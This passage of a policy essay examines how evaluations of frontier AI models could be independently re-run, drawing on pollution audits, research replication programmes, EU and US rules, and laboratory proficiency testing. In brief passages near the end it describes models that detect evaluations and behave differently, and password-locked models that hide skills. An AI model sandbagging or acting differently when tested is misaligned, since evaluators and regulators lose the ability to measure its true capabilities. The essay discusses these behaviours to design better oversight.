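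About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL, a research network that several of the researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, unless pollution was far above the limit, so accurate reports posed the greatest risk to these plants. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

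The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants affect the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so this evidence is not experimental. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win them business if they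 weren't assigned at random.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that prevents regulators and auditors from choosing who audits whom. But the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Applying the Gujarat system to AI evaluators

Some researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them, because technology companies can compromise auditors through nondisclosure agreements and financial ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let clients pay auditors directly but add safeguards: public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, limits on selling other services to the same client,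 and disclosure of the audit's terms.

Gujarat's experience gives reason to doubt that such safeguards are enough on their own. Under its old system, auditors could serve a client only for a limited time and faced disqualification for dishonesty, but more than a quarter of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. However, the regulator hardly used the reports, so the false readings also reflect a lack of enforcement. AI evaluators publish some of their work and care about their reputation among researchers, which may keep them more honest than Gujarat's auditors were.

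The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over either. There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent scores as Gujarat's auditors did. Weak elicitation is a more likely problem, and Gujarat's accuracy bonus is poorly suited to it. Suppose an evaluator works hard on the 100 hacking tasks and gets the model to solve 28, while a back-checker using basic prompts gets only 20. If the bonus depended on matching the back-check, the evaluator would earn less for the better measurement. A fund could instead reduce an evaluator's pay only if the back-checker got a clearly higher score and the logs showed that the extra successes were genuine. Evaluators would then have a reason to try at least as hard as the back-checker.

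Back-checking is easier for AI in one respect, because a model snapshot stays the same. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two readings can differ even when both are reported honestly.

The small number of AI evaluations is a bigger obstacle. A Gujarat audit team could serve up to 15 plants a year. If each report had a one-in-five chance of a back-check, a team with 15 reports would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of facing at least one. An AI evaluator that produced three reports a year would face none in about half of all years. The fund could instead back-check half of all evaluations, which would raise that evaluator's chance of at least one check a year to 88%. At the earlier estimate of $20,000 per re-run, this would add an average of $10,000 to the cost of each evaluation.

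Random assignment would also be difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified for the same standard measurements. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons, and a new evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where starting with a new client is expensive. A fund could, for example, assign an evaluator to a developer for two or three years before rotating in another.

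Finally, the dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. Without that power, a central fund could still make AI evaluations more accurate, but a developer would have less reason to act on the results.

### The Replication Games

The Institute for Replication, based at the University of Ottawa, rewards people who check published research mainly with co-authorship. Its best-known programme is the Replication Games, one-day events at which teams of three to five researchers re-analyse recent papers, mostly in economics and political science. *Replication games* (Brodeur, Dreber and Hoces de la Guardia, 2023) describes events with about 65 participants and 15 papers each. The teams write reports, which the institute combines into large "meta-papers". Participants can choose to be named on both, according to a description of one event by the UK Reproducibility Network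 (UKRN).

The format has grown quickly. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a meta-paper published in *Nature*, reports 80 events and more than 3,500 participants by late 2025. It covers the first 110 papers, some from the Games and some from researchers the institute's editors recommended.

The teams first re-ran the original code on the original data and reproduced the published results for 85% of the papers. They then changed the analysis in reasonable ways, for instance by adding control variables or leaving out outliers, and 72% of the originally statistically significant results remained significant and in the same direction. The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Many did not affect the conclusions, but some were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations.

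The teams found those errors because they could read the code. An exact repeat would not have revealed most of them, just as it would not reveal the faulty scoring program in the hypothetical hacking test.

These figures are probably better than those for the two fields as a whole. The papers came from leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and the institute did not choose them at random. Fewer results held up when more experienced teams checked them, perhaps because those teams were better at spotting problems. If so, a programme that relies on beginners will pass some flawed work.

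The Games seem to have kept overturn bias fairly low. The institute tells participants that the aim is to test a result, not to break it, and only 3.6% of teams said they chose a paper because they doubted its main findings. Participants get their co-authorship whether or not they find a problem. The institute also sends each report to the original authors before publishing it. About 95% of those contacted replied, and some disagreement remained over only 23% of the papers. These exchanges seem much less hostile than Gertler and colleagues' account of authors and replicators as antagonists would suggest, though authors who have already had to publish their data have less to hide.

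Running the programme takes a moderate amount of money and a lot of unpaid time. Open Philanthropy recommended an early grant of $464,698 to the institute, and Good Ventures' *University of Ottawa — Institute for Replication (2024)* records a further $1,005,774 over two years. If the second grant paid only for the Games, which take place every two weeks, it would come to about $19,000 per event.

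The unpaid work is worth more than that. Although the Games last a day, teams spent an average of 13 active days on each paper. Even if only one member worked on each of those days, the labour would cost about $10,000 per paper at the $200,000 salary assumed earlier for engineers. Paying researchers directly can cost less than this, at least for funders. Open Philanthropy also recommended €75,000 for a German institute to replicate 30 development economics papers, or €2,500 each.

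Co-authorship is a weak incentive for finishing the work. *Replication Games* (Lehmann, 2026) is a critical account of two events. Lehmann withdrew from the first because the team planned to use unfamiliar software and could not settle on a paper. At the second, one teammate had prepared well, one had not prepared, one had joined too late to prepare and one did not turn up. The organisers had also given another team the same paper by mistake, and both teams made the same changes to the analysis. Lehmann blames the lack of consequences for team members, who are unpaid, share the credit with strangers they may never meet again, and so each have a reason to leave the work to the others.

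This is one person's experience, but an organiser replied and confirmed much of it. The organiser was trying out a follow-up meeting with each team a week after the event. Lehmann suggested a more prestigious event, open only to teams that had already completed good replications, and later decided to attend another of the Games.

Participants at the Games mostly rely on public data. For research based on private data, the Institute for Replication (2023) offered co-authorship and up to $5,000 per replication. Access is a harder problem for AI evaluations, because researchers can sometimes apply for the private data used in an original study, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model.

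AI may soon do more of this work. Open Philanthropy recommended $174,112 for a series of Games that randomly gave some teams help from language models. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, finding that AI help gave teams no advantage over those working without it. The result may already be out of date, because the experiment used older models than today's, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If agents can now rebuild a test from its description, the 13 days of labour could shrink considerably, and access would account for more of the difficulty.

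### Registered reports, error bounties and machine-learning challenges

Registered reports remove the reward for a particular result. A journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data and, if it accepts the plan, promises to publish the study whatever the outcome. Researchers receive no extra money, but they can be sure of a publication, which replicators usually can't. Many psychologists have used the format for replications.

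The registered report format seems to change what journals publish. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random, so part of the gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for doubtful hypotheses, including findings they suspect won't replicate.

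A similar agreement could help AI evaluators. Before anyone knew the new score, the developer and the evaluator would agree on the model snapshot, the tasks, how close the two scores must be to count as a match, and which text might need redaction. The developer would also give permission to publish then, so it could still remove dangerous details but could not refuse publication after seeing the result. The evaluator would be sure of a publication even if the re-run only confirmed the original score.

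The University of Bern's ERROR programme, which began in 2024, pays people to look for mistakes in published papers. It has a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs to check about 100 papers over four years. A reviewer can earn up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious any errors are. The original authors have to agree to the review. They receive a small payment for cooperating and another if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The first published review found only minor errors.

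ERROR's bonus gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate errors, but they receive a fixed fee even if they find none, and someone else judges how serious each error is. The need for authors' consent is probably a bigger problem. Authors who suspect a serious mistake in their work can decline, so the error rate in ERROR's sample may be lower than in the wider literature. A voluntary scheme for AI developers would have the same weakness.

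Machine learning has relied mostly on volunteers. In 2018, Joelle Pineau and colleagues began a series of reproducibility challenges in which participants, many of them students on university courses, try to reproduce papers from leading conferences. In the challenge for the NeurIPS 2019 conference, participants claimed 173 papers, and the organisers selected 10 reports for publication in a journal. Students learn from the exercise even if nobody publishes their report, so the challenges can attract many people at little cost. But a student who fails to reproduce a paper may have made a mistake, and the organisers need experienced reviewers to judge whether the problem is in the paper or in the student's work.

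Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a more prestigious reward in 2025. They want machine-learning conferences to create a "refutations and critiques" track, where researchers could publish evidence that earlier papers were wrong or misleading. This would help because a critique that appears only on social media brings its author little credit and is easy to miss.

The proposed track would do less for replication in general, because it has no obvious place for confirmations. In the earlier example, a researcher earned 6 units of credit for overturning a score, 0.5 for confirming it, and 10 for a successful benchmark. Suppose a refutation track raised the credit for overturning a score to 10. With a 15% chance of overturning the score, the re-run would be worth 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 10 = 1.925 units, compared with 5 for attempting the benchmark. The track would make replication slightly more attractive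 and overturn bias much worse. A track that also accepted confirmations of important results would be better on both counts.

### Paid replication in AI safety

Second Look Research grew out of a student's online complaint that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate, and that one got good statistics only because of a very specific evaluation set-up. The student estimated that a small team of people early in their careers could check most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year, and asked why nobody paid for this.

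Money did not seem to be the main obstacle. One reader expected to donate at least $100,000 in the first year if the team looked competent, and another, who helped to run a grant-making fund, was confident that such an organisation could easily raise money. Neither made a firm promise, but both were commenting on a short post by a student with no organisation. The field may have had a greater shortage of people willing to do the work.

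Under the founding plan, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the team starts by reimplementing the original work. It then looks for weaknesses, such as an effect that appears in only one family of models, a baseline that the original authors implemented badly, or a limitation visible in the code but missing from the paper. If the original authors still disagree after giving feedback, the team publishes their comments with its report.

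The plan lists five criteria for choosing papers:

- how much the paper influences public discussion, policy or the practices of leading developers
- how much other research depends on it
- how likely it seems to fail
- how much time and money the replication would take
- how recent it is, since a check within a few weeks is more useful to other researchers

The third criterion makes sense for a team with limited time, but the failure rate among the chosen papers will be higher than the rate in the field. The founder knows it is tempting to look for bad papers, and expects most replications to find that everything works, with two very minor issues at most. The team has also considered letting other researchers vote on what to replicate. Adding a few randomly chosen papers would be a simple way to estimate how common problems are.

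In summer 2026, Second Look ran a replication fellowship. It says that many of its most interesting results came from repeating experiments on newer or more capable models. For example, Google's experiments on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning gave similar results with GPT-5.5, which is far more capable than the models Google tested. Repeating an experiment on a newer model is an extension, but it is more informative than most extensions because the team first reproduces the original result and so knows that its code works.

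The team planned to have an undergraduate run such extensions whenever a new model came out. The plan called for a part-time pilot in autumn 2026, and a more experienced colleague would read each write-up before publication. The team would also post uneventful results on its website, so readers could tell an experiment that found nothing new from one that nobody had run.

Second Look argues that developers and established evaluators already run the most useful tests of capability and risk when a new model comes out. It therefore prefers experiments that they leave out, and does not intend to replicate dangerous-capability evaluations. This is a sensible way for a small team to avoid duplicating work, but the team's skills would be just as useful for repeating those evaluations if a developer gave it access.

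Smaller programmes pay individuals. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has made 77 "rapid grants" totalling just over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most paid for computing and model access for people running evaluations, training small models or replicating safety research. The Echo Prize pays people to replicate foundational results in AI safety, starting with students because they cost less. Max Niederman, its main funder, runs it with a campus representative at the University of California, Berkeley. There is little public evidence yet of how many replications the prize has produced or how good they are.

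A grant pays for the computing before the work starts, so a student with no savings can take part, but the funder risks getting nothing useful. With a prize, the funder pays only for finished work, and participants who fail lose what they spent.

### Bounties or salaries

People often asked Second Look's founder why the team hired staff instead of offering bounties. The founder answered that the incentives from bounties weren't strong enough. Computing alone could cost thousands of dollars even for a minimal replication, and bounties large enough to cover ambitious projects would be hard to organise.

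Yet a reader of the founder's original post had offered a $500 bounty for replicating the unnamed paper with the misleading statistics. The reader would pay $250 for a good-faith attempt and another $250 if a third party judged that the paper did not replicate. The founder expected to accept the offer and thought the work would not get done otherwise. Small bounties can therefore lead to some replications, at least when the replicator is a student and the computing is cheap.

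The same offer shows how a bounty can create overturn bias even if nobody cheats. The founder estimated that a proper check would take about 10 hours and was 98% sure the paper would fail. Someone who agreed would expect to earn $250 + 0.98 × $250 = $495, or about $50 an hour. Someone who thought the paper had only a 15% chance of failing would expect $287.50, or about $29 an hour. The bounty is therefore most attractive to people who have already decided the result is wrong. Paying the full $500 for any competent attempt would remove this difference.

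Bounties and salaried teams compare as follows:

| | Bounty | Salaried team |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The funder pays for completed checks, but the replicator may have to pay for computing | About $200,000 a year for a small junior team, whatever it produces |
| Skill | Can attract a specialist in exactly the right problem, or a beginner | Staff gain experience and can reuse code |
| Access | Usually limited to public models, code and logs | Can negotiate with developers and build a secure testing environment |
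| Overturn bias | Strong if payment depends on finding a fault | Weaker, though striking results may still help with fundraising |

Access is the decisive difference for the most dangerous evaluations. A developer is unlikely to give an unprotected version of its model to anyone who answers an advertisement, and doing so would be irresponsible after the break-ins of 2026. A permanent team can pass security checks, spread the cost of safe infrastructure over many re-runs and keep its tools ready for the short period before a release. Such a team also fits Romero's case for specialist replicators. But a salaried team that depends on one developer for access could lose that access by contradicting the developer, so its funding should come from another source, as the Gujarat auditors' did.

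Bounties are better suited to errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm. If the developer published the logs and scoring code for the 100 hacking tasks, with dangerous details removed, it could offer a reward for any mistake that changed the score by more than a few points. Somebody would need to notice that the scoring code rejected flags followed by a full stop, but a judge could confirm this in minutes by rescoring the same answers. Rescoring would also expose exaggerated claims, so the reward would do little to encourage false accusations.

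## Laws, standards and accreditation that could require re-runs

A well-funded replication team can't re-run a private evaluation if the developer refuses to share the model and the test files. A law could compel the developer to share them. It could also create steady demand for re-runs, which would give evaluators a reason to hire staff and build secure facilities. The main European and American rules don't do this yet. They mostly require developers to disclose what they did or to let outsiders run new tests.

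| Rule | Status | Replication of the developer's tests | New outside tests | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Optional | Required, with two exemptions | To the EU's AI Office, and partly to the public |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force since August 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | On request, to the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | To the public |
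| AI Risk Evaluation Act | US Senate bill | No | Required | To the federal government |

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice describes how they can do so. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out in July 2025. Signatories must have qualified independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The code exempts models comparable to one already shown to be safe, and companies that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

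Outsiders can meet this requirement by running their own tests, which is what developers usually commission. Fortune (2026) reports that some people think the Act and the code imply a need for independent auditors. Even if they are right, an auditor could probably satisfy both without repeating any existing tests.

The code comes closer to replication in its definition of rigour. A rigorous evaluation must be reproducible, meaning that other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can demonstrate this by having an independent third party successfully reproduce the evaluation, but it can also rely on peer review, give the AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation, or use public tools and standards. A company that wants to save money will presumably choose one of the other options, since none of them requires anyone to run the test again.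 Giving the AI Office the data, code and documentation would still be useful, because it would then have much of what a later re-run needs.

The code's definition of independence is stricter than current practice. An independent evaluator can't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. This could exclude a contractor that gets much of its income from one developer, though a firm with many clients might qualify.

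The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator may also keep evaluators scarce, because new evaluators will have few customers if developers use it often. The Berlin think tank interface recommended requiring outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. It argued that this certainty would help new evaluation organisations enter the market. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, so that developers would trust them with confidential information.

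The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose matching their three access levels to three standards in the code: black-box access for current best practice, partial access to a model's internals for the state of the art, and full access for more innovative work. They also say that sustained access to the same model snapshot is important for replication.

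### The Commission's power to test models itself

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. The legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, allows this when the Commission lacks the information to judge whether a company complies with the EU AI Act, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

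*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details, and its access rules would suit a replicator well. The European Commission can demand any access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and the computers that run it. It can set a minimum connection speed, so a developer couldn't slow the tests with a strict rate limit. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so the developer couldn't see the Commission's questions.

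In comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed access to weights because tests through an ordinary connection can miss some risks. A direct re-run would depend more on the developer's test files than on the weights, and those files aren't on the regulation's list of what the Commission can access. The Commission would probably have to request them under Article 91, which separately lets it demand information.

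When the Commission chooses experts, it has to consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert, but they don't choose one. This is a clear improvement on developers hiring their own testers. However, many people who know how to elicit dangerous capabilities have recently worked for a developer, so a strict reading of the rule could leave very few candidates.

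The Commission therefore has the legal power to repeat a developer's evaluation, but no duty to. It doesn't have to test a fixed share of models or select any at random. If it acts mainly on warnings, it will seldom check reassuringly low scores. The regulation's articles on evaluations don't require it to publish the results either.

The power may still make developers more careful. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Few people will need to know those models' scores by then.

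### American laws and bills

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The summary must include the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer can report that none were. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

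SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A re-run could provide evidence of a false statement, but the law gives nobody the access needed to carry one out. It requires far less detail than the reporting checklist of McCaslin and colleagues, so most published summaries will be of little help to a replicator.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The programme would run its own tests, some of them classified, which would not necessarily repeat the developer's. Its staff could compare the two sets of results, but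 outsiders might never see the comparison. Other proposals in Congress would override state AI laws, which could remove SB 53's disclosure duties.

In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a voluntary programme in which developers submit models for testing on data that it keeps secret. ANSI (2026), the American standards body, says that NIST will publish the results and that participants can compare models on the same data and metrics. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the isolated environment that keeps the questions out of training data. However, NIST is running new tests rather than repeating earlier ones, and a developer that expects an embarrassing score can choose not to take part.

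### Standards from evaluators and auditors

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, published one called AEF-1 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. A replicator could cite AEF-1 when negotiating with a developer, but the standard does not address whether anyone repeats an evaluation.

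Guidance from governments and developers has a similar emphasis. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members jointly tested Llama 3.1 under the network's previous name, has published best practice for third-party evaluators. In its advice on standards, OpenAI covers what evaluators should disclose but doesn't ask for a second team to repeat the test. Better reports would make replication easier, but an evaluator could follow all this advice without giving anyone a reason to re-run its work.

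*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, and many co-authors, does make replication part of a standard. It proposes four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length | What the auditor does with the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Runs its own tests and largely trusts the company's account |
| 2, moderate | Months | Reproduces a sample of internal evaluations |
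| 3, high | Several years | Watches tests and decisions as they happen, with full access |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Looks for deliberate deception, with several independent teams |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought the two highest levels needed more research. At level 2, an auditor who reproduces a sample of results can discover that a company reported only its favourable ones or did not run its tests as described. The auditor would also check that the tested model was the one released, which would have explained part of the o3 discrepancy much sooner.

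They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Re-running five cyber evaluations at $20,000 each would make up about a tenth of the level 2 figure. Most of the money would go on work such as interviews, document review and attacks on the model's safeguards.

A correct score can still mislead, because customers might be using a different version or set-up from the one tested. A developer may have several versions of a model, and an auditor might examine the best-behaved one. Giving a tested model a new tool can also change what it can do. If a model scored 20 out of 100 and a replicator got the same result, that would confirm the score only for the version and set-up tested.

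The proposed audits would be voluntary unless someone required them. The proposal suggests that governments do so when buying AI systems, especially for health and defence, and that insurers could create further demand. It also calls for one body to accredit auditors and another to inspect their work, the latter modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Replication would depend on whether a buyer specified level 2, because a contract that required only "an audit" could be satisfied at level 1, without any re-runs.

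### Tying the strength of a claim to the evidence

Conferences can refuse to publish claims that nobody can check. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to do this for papers about the safety of frontier models. Authors would list each safety claim, state exactly which version and set-up they tested, and place the claim in one of three tiers:

- **Public:** Authors release the prompts, code, scoring rubrics and model identifiers that others need to repeat the test. The claim can then have its full ordinary strength.
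- **Controlled:** If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The authors can make a strong but qualified claim.
- **Restricted:** If even confidential review is impossible, authors can describe the result as context. They can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

In the invented cyber evaluation, the developer could claim that its model was below the threshold if it published all 100 tasks. If it showed them only to the panel, it could make the same claim with caveats. If it showed them to nobody, it could report that it had run the test but could not conclude that the model was safe.

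The proposal makes the public claims easier to replicate, but it doesn't pay anyone to replicate them. For controlled claims, it mainly provides methodology review. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up paper about biological and other weapons risks, based on 2,400 private prompts. Nobody reruns the prompts, but the panel notices that the model grading the answers disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200, and that the authors had not allowed for this when they compared the score with the threshold.

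They estimate that such a review would take 40 to 60 hours per paper, or $4,000 to $6,000 at $100 an hour. By the earlier estimate, the tokens for the cyber re-run would cost about the same. The panel could therefore add a re-run of computerised tests at moderate cost if it had access to the model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. They respond well to the worry that dangerous details can't be published, pointing out that the controlled and restricted tiers don't require publication. They also respond well to the objection that laboratory tests are a poor guide to real use, saying that authors would have to state the difference and limit their claims accordingly.

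Vishwarupe and colleagues' replies to objections about industry are weaker. Companies don't need a conference's approval to release a model, and strict rules might drive them to publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that companies value the prestige of peer review, and that a company's inability to show its evidence even to a confidential panel is informative. But developers usually justify releases in model reports, which NeurIPS doesn't review. A company could submit its methods to the conference and claim only on its own website that the model is safe. The rule would have more effect if regulators or large customers adopted the same tiers for model reports.

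The last objection is that insiders could capture the panel or leak its material. The proposal would limit members to three-year terms, exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, and record who opened each file. In the main text, only academics and staff of government institutes are eligible, but an appendix also allows independent evaluators such as METR if no single developer provides most of their funding. The narrower rule is safer, but it would exclude many of the people best able to spot weak elicitation.

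The plan would introduce a checklist in the first year, a trial panel for at most five papers in the second, and visible labels and penalties in the third. The checklist would need no secure facilities, so NeurIPS could adopt it even if the panel proved impractical.

### Laboratories that have to pass the same test

Medical laboratories, food testers and others take regular proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, which analyse it without knowing the answer. The organiser then compares each result *x* with a reference value *X*, often using the score *z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*, where *σ* is the spread considered acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score above 3 or below −3 is a failure.

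Demand for proficiency tests is steady because laboratories need them to stay in business. American law requires medical laboratories to take the tests for many of the analyses they offer, typically with five samples three times a year, and a laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose the right to do the analysis. A laboratory that sends its test samples to another laboratory to check the answer can lose its certificate. The main international standard for accrediting laboratories also requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible.

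The rules are stricter for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty banning them, designates laboratories to analyse samples from inspections. To qualify, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and a B in three consecutive tests, each of which gives it about two weeks to identify the relevant chemicals in test samples. Laboratories must keep taking tests to stay designated. When inspectors send a real sample away for analysis, the treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse it. Because the second analysis is part of the procedure, no laboratory has to give up more prestigious work to provide it.

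The joint test of Llama 3.1 was close to a proficiency test for AI evaluators. If the reference had been 95.6%, the average of the British and American maths scores, and *σ* had been 2 points, Singapore's first result of 89.9% would have had a *z* of about −2.9, close to failure. After debugging, its result of 96.2% would have had a *z* of 0.3.

An average is a poor reference if every evaluator makes the same mistake, so organisers could plant problems with known answers. They could give evaluators the faulty program that rejects flags followed by a full stop and see who spots the fault and reports 28 instead of 20. They could also train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then see which evaluators can draw the skill out without it. An accreditation body could require evaluators to pass such tests every year. The tests would show which evaluators a regulator could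 trust to check developers' scores, though they wouldn't check any particular developer's score themselves.

### Cars from the showroom and drugs tested twice

American car manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. The government then buys some cars from dealers and crash-tests them, and a failure can lead to a recall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also buys cars from dealers for its ratings. Buying anonymously prevents a manufacturer from supplying a specially strengthened car.

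An AI evaluator could similarly test models through an ordinary customer account to check whether the released version differs from the one in the model report. But the public model might refuse dangerous tasks, so this method works better for testing safeguards than dangerous capabilities. The result would also come too late to affect the release.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so repeating the tests would have confirmed the false result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. A model that detects an evaluation could cause the same problem, so some checks should change the test's appearance while keeping its difficulty the same.

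Drug companies repeat their own trials because they can't sell a drug otherwise. A 1962 US law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of effectiveness, and for decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally took the plural to mean at least two trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in one trial, it has about a 0.06% chance of looking effective in both of two independent trials.

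This calculation accounts for chance but not for a flaw that both trials share, and the company runs both. The FDA partly compensates by re-analysing the patient data itself. It has also become more willing to accept a single trial with other supporting evidence, which a 1997 law allowed. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one trial would become the default. The change shows how pressure for faster approval can weaken even a decades-old replication requirement. AI developers release models far more often than drug companies release drugs, so a similar rule for AI would face more pressure.

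### An invented pool for re-running evaluations

Suppose developers publish 40 important capability evaluations a year, and a law makes them pay a levy into a pool that funds re-runs. Every result near a threshold is re-run, and each of the others has a 10% chance of a re-run.

If four of the results far from a threshold are misreported, the pool has a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% chance of re-running at least one of them, which is too low to rely on. A higher re-run rate would add little to the total cost, because the pool needs a secure facility and permanent staff however many results it re-runs. The table assumes fixed costs of $1.5 million a year, $20,000 per re-run and six results near a threshold.

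| Chance of a random re-run | At least one of the four re-run | Expected re-runs a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 9.4 | $1.69 million |
| 20% | 59% | 12.8 | $1.76 million |
| 50% | 94% | 23 | $1.96 million |

Going from 10% to 50% raises the cost by about 16% and nearly triples the chance of selecting a bad result. The true costs would be higher if the evaluations included uplift trials, and the pool might only re-analyse the data from those trials.

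A re-run can miss an error, particularly if the pool uses the original scoring program. If re-runs find 70% of errors, the chance of catching at least one falls from 34% to 25% at the lower rate, and from 94% to 82% at the higher one. The pool should therefore read the logs and rebuild the scoring as well as repeat the run.

Penalties would also have to account for the chance of getting caught. A developer might, for example, save $5 million by deliberately understating a score to avoid a delay. With a 10% chance of a re-run and a 70% chance that the re-run exposes the deception, the penalty would have to exceed about $71 million to make cheating unprofitable. With a 50% chance of a re-run, it would have to exceed about $14 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low in either case. Honest mistakes should lead to corrections instead of fines, or developers will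 have a strong reason to hide them.

Developers would pay into the pool in proportion to their revenue, whether or not it selected their results for a re-run. Tech Policy Press published a voluntary version, in which leading companies would pay into a common fund and the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founders and provide the first instalment. A voluntary fund could start sooner than a levy, but a company could leave after an embarrassing re-run, and an industry body that controlled the budget could keep it too small. The pool would pay replicators a flat fee whatever they found, as the central fund in the Gujarat trial did at first.

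Before release, each developer would deposit the snapshot, tasks, harness, scoring code and logs. The pool would draw its random sample only afterwards, so developers would have to prepare every evaluation as if someone might repeat it. The pool, not the developer, would assign the replicator. Selection must be random because a developer could otherwise avoid checks by reporting a score well below the threshold.

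The pool would publish every comparison in the same format, including those that simply confirm the original result. The developer would have ten working days to point out factual errors and dangerous details, but could not block publication. A government institute could settle disputes about what to redact.

Random re-runs needn't delay a release, since their main purpose is to keep developers careful. But when a result is near a threshold, a re-run might change the decision. The developer could wait for the re-run, or release the model immediately with the stronger safeguards required above the threshold and remove them if the re-run confirmed the low score. With those safeguards in place, a slow pool would inconvenience the developer without exposing the public to the risk. For downloadable models, waiting would be the only safe option, because users could remove the safeguards.

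Replicators might go easy on companies they hoped to work for. Waiting periods between jobs would help, and so would having a second replicator check their work, but both are difficult in a field with so few experts. The pool would have more replicators to choose from if it accredited foreign institutes and university groups that passed proficiency tests.

A pool that stored unprotected models from every developer would be an especially attractive target for thieves. The models should stay on the developers' own computers, and the pool should connect through temporary accounts that give each replicator only the access the test requires. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Separate teams for each developer would reduce this risk, but they would be less able to use what they learned from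 one company's mistakes to find the same mistakes at another.
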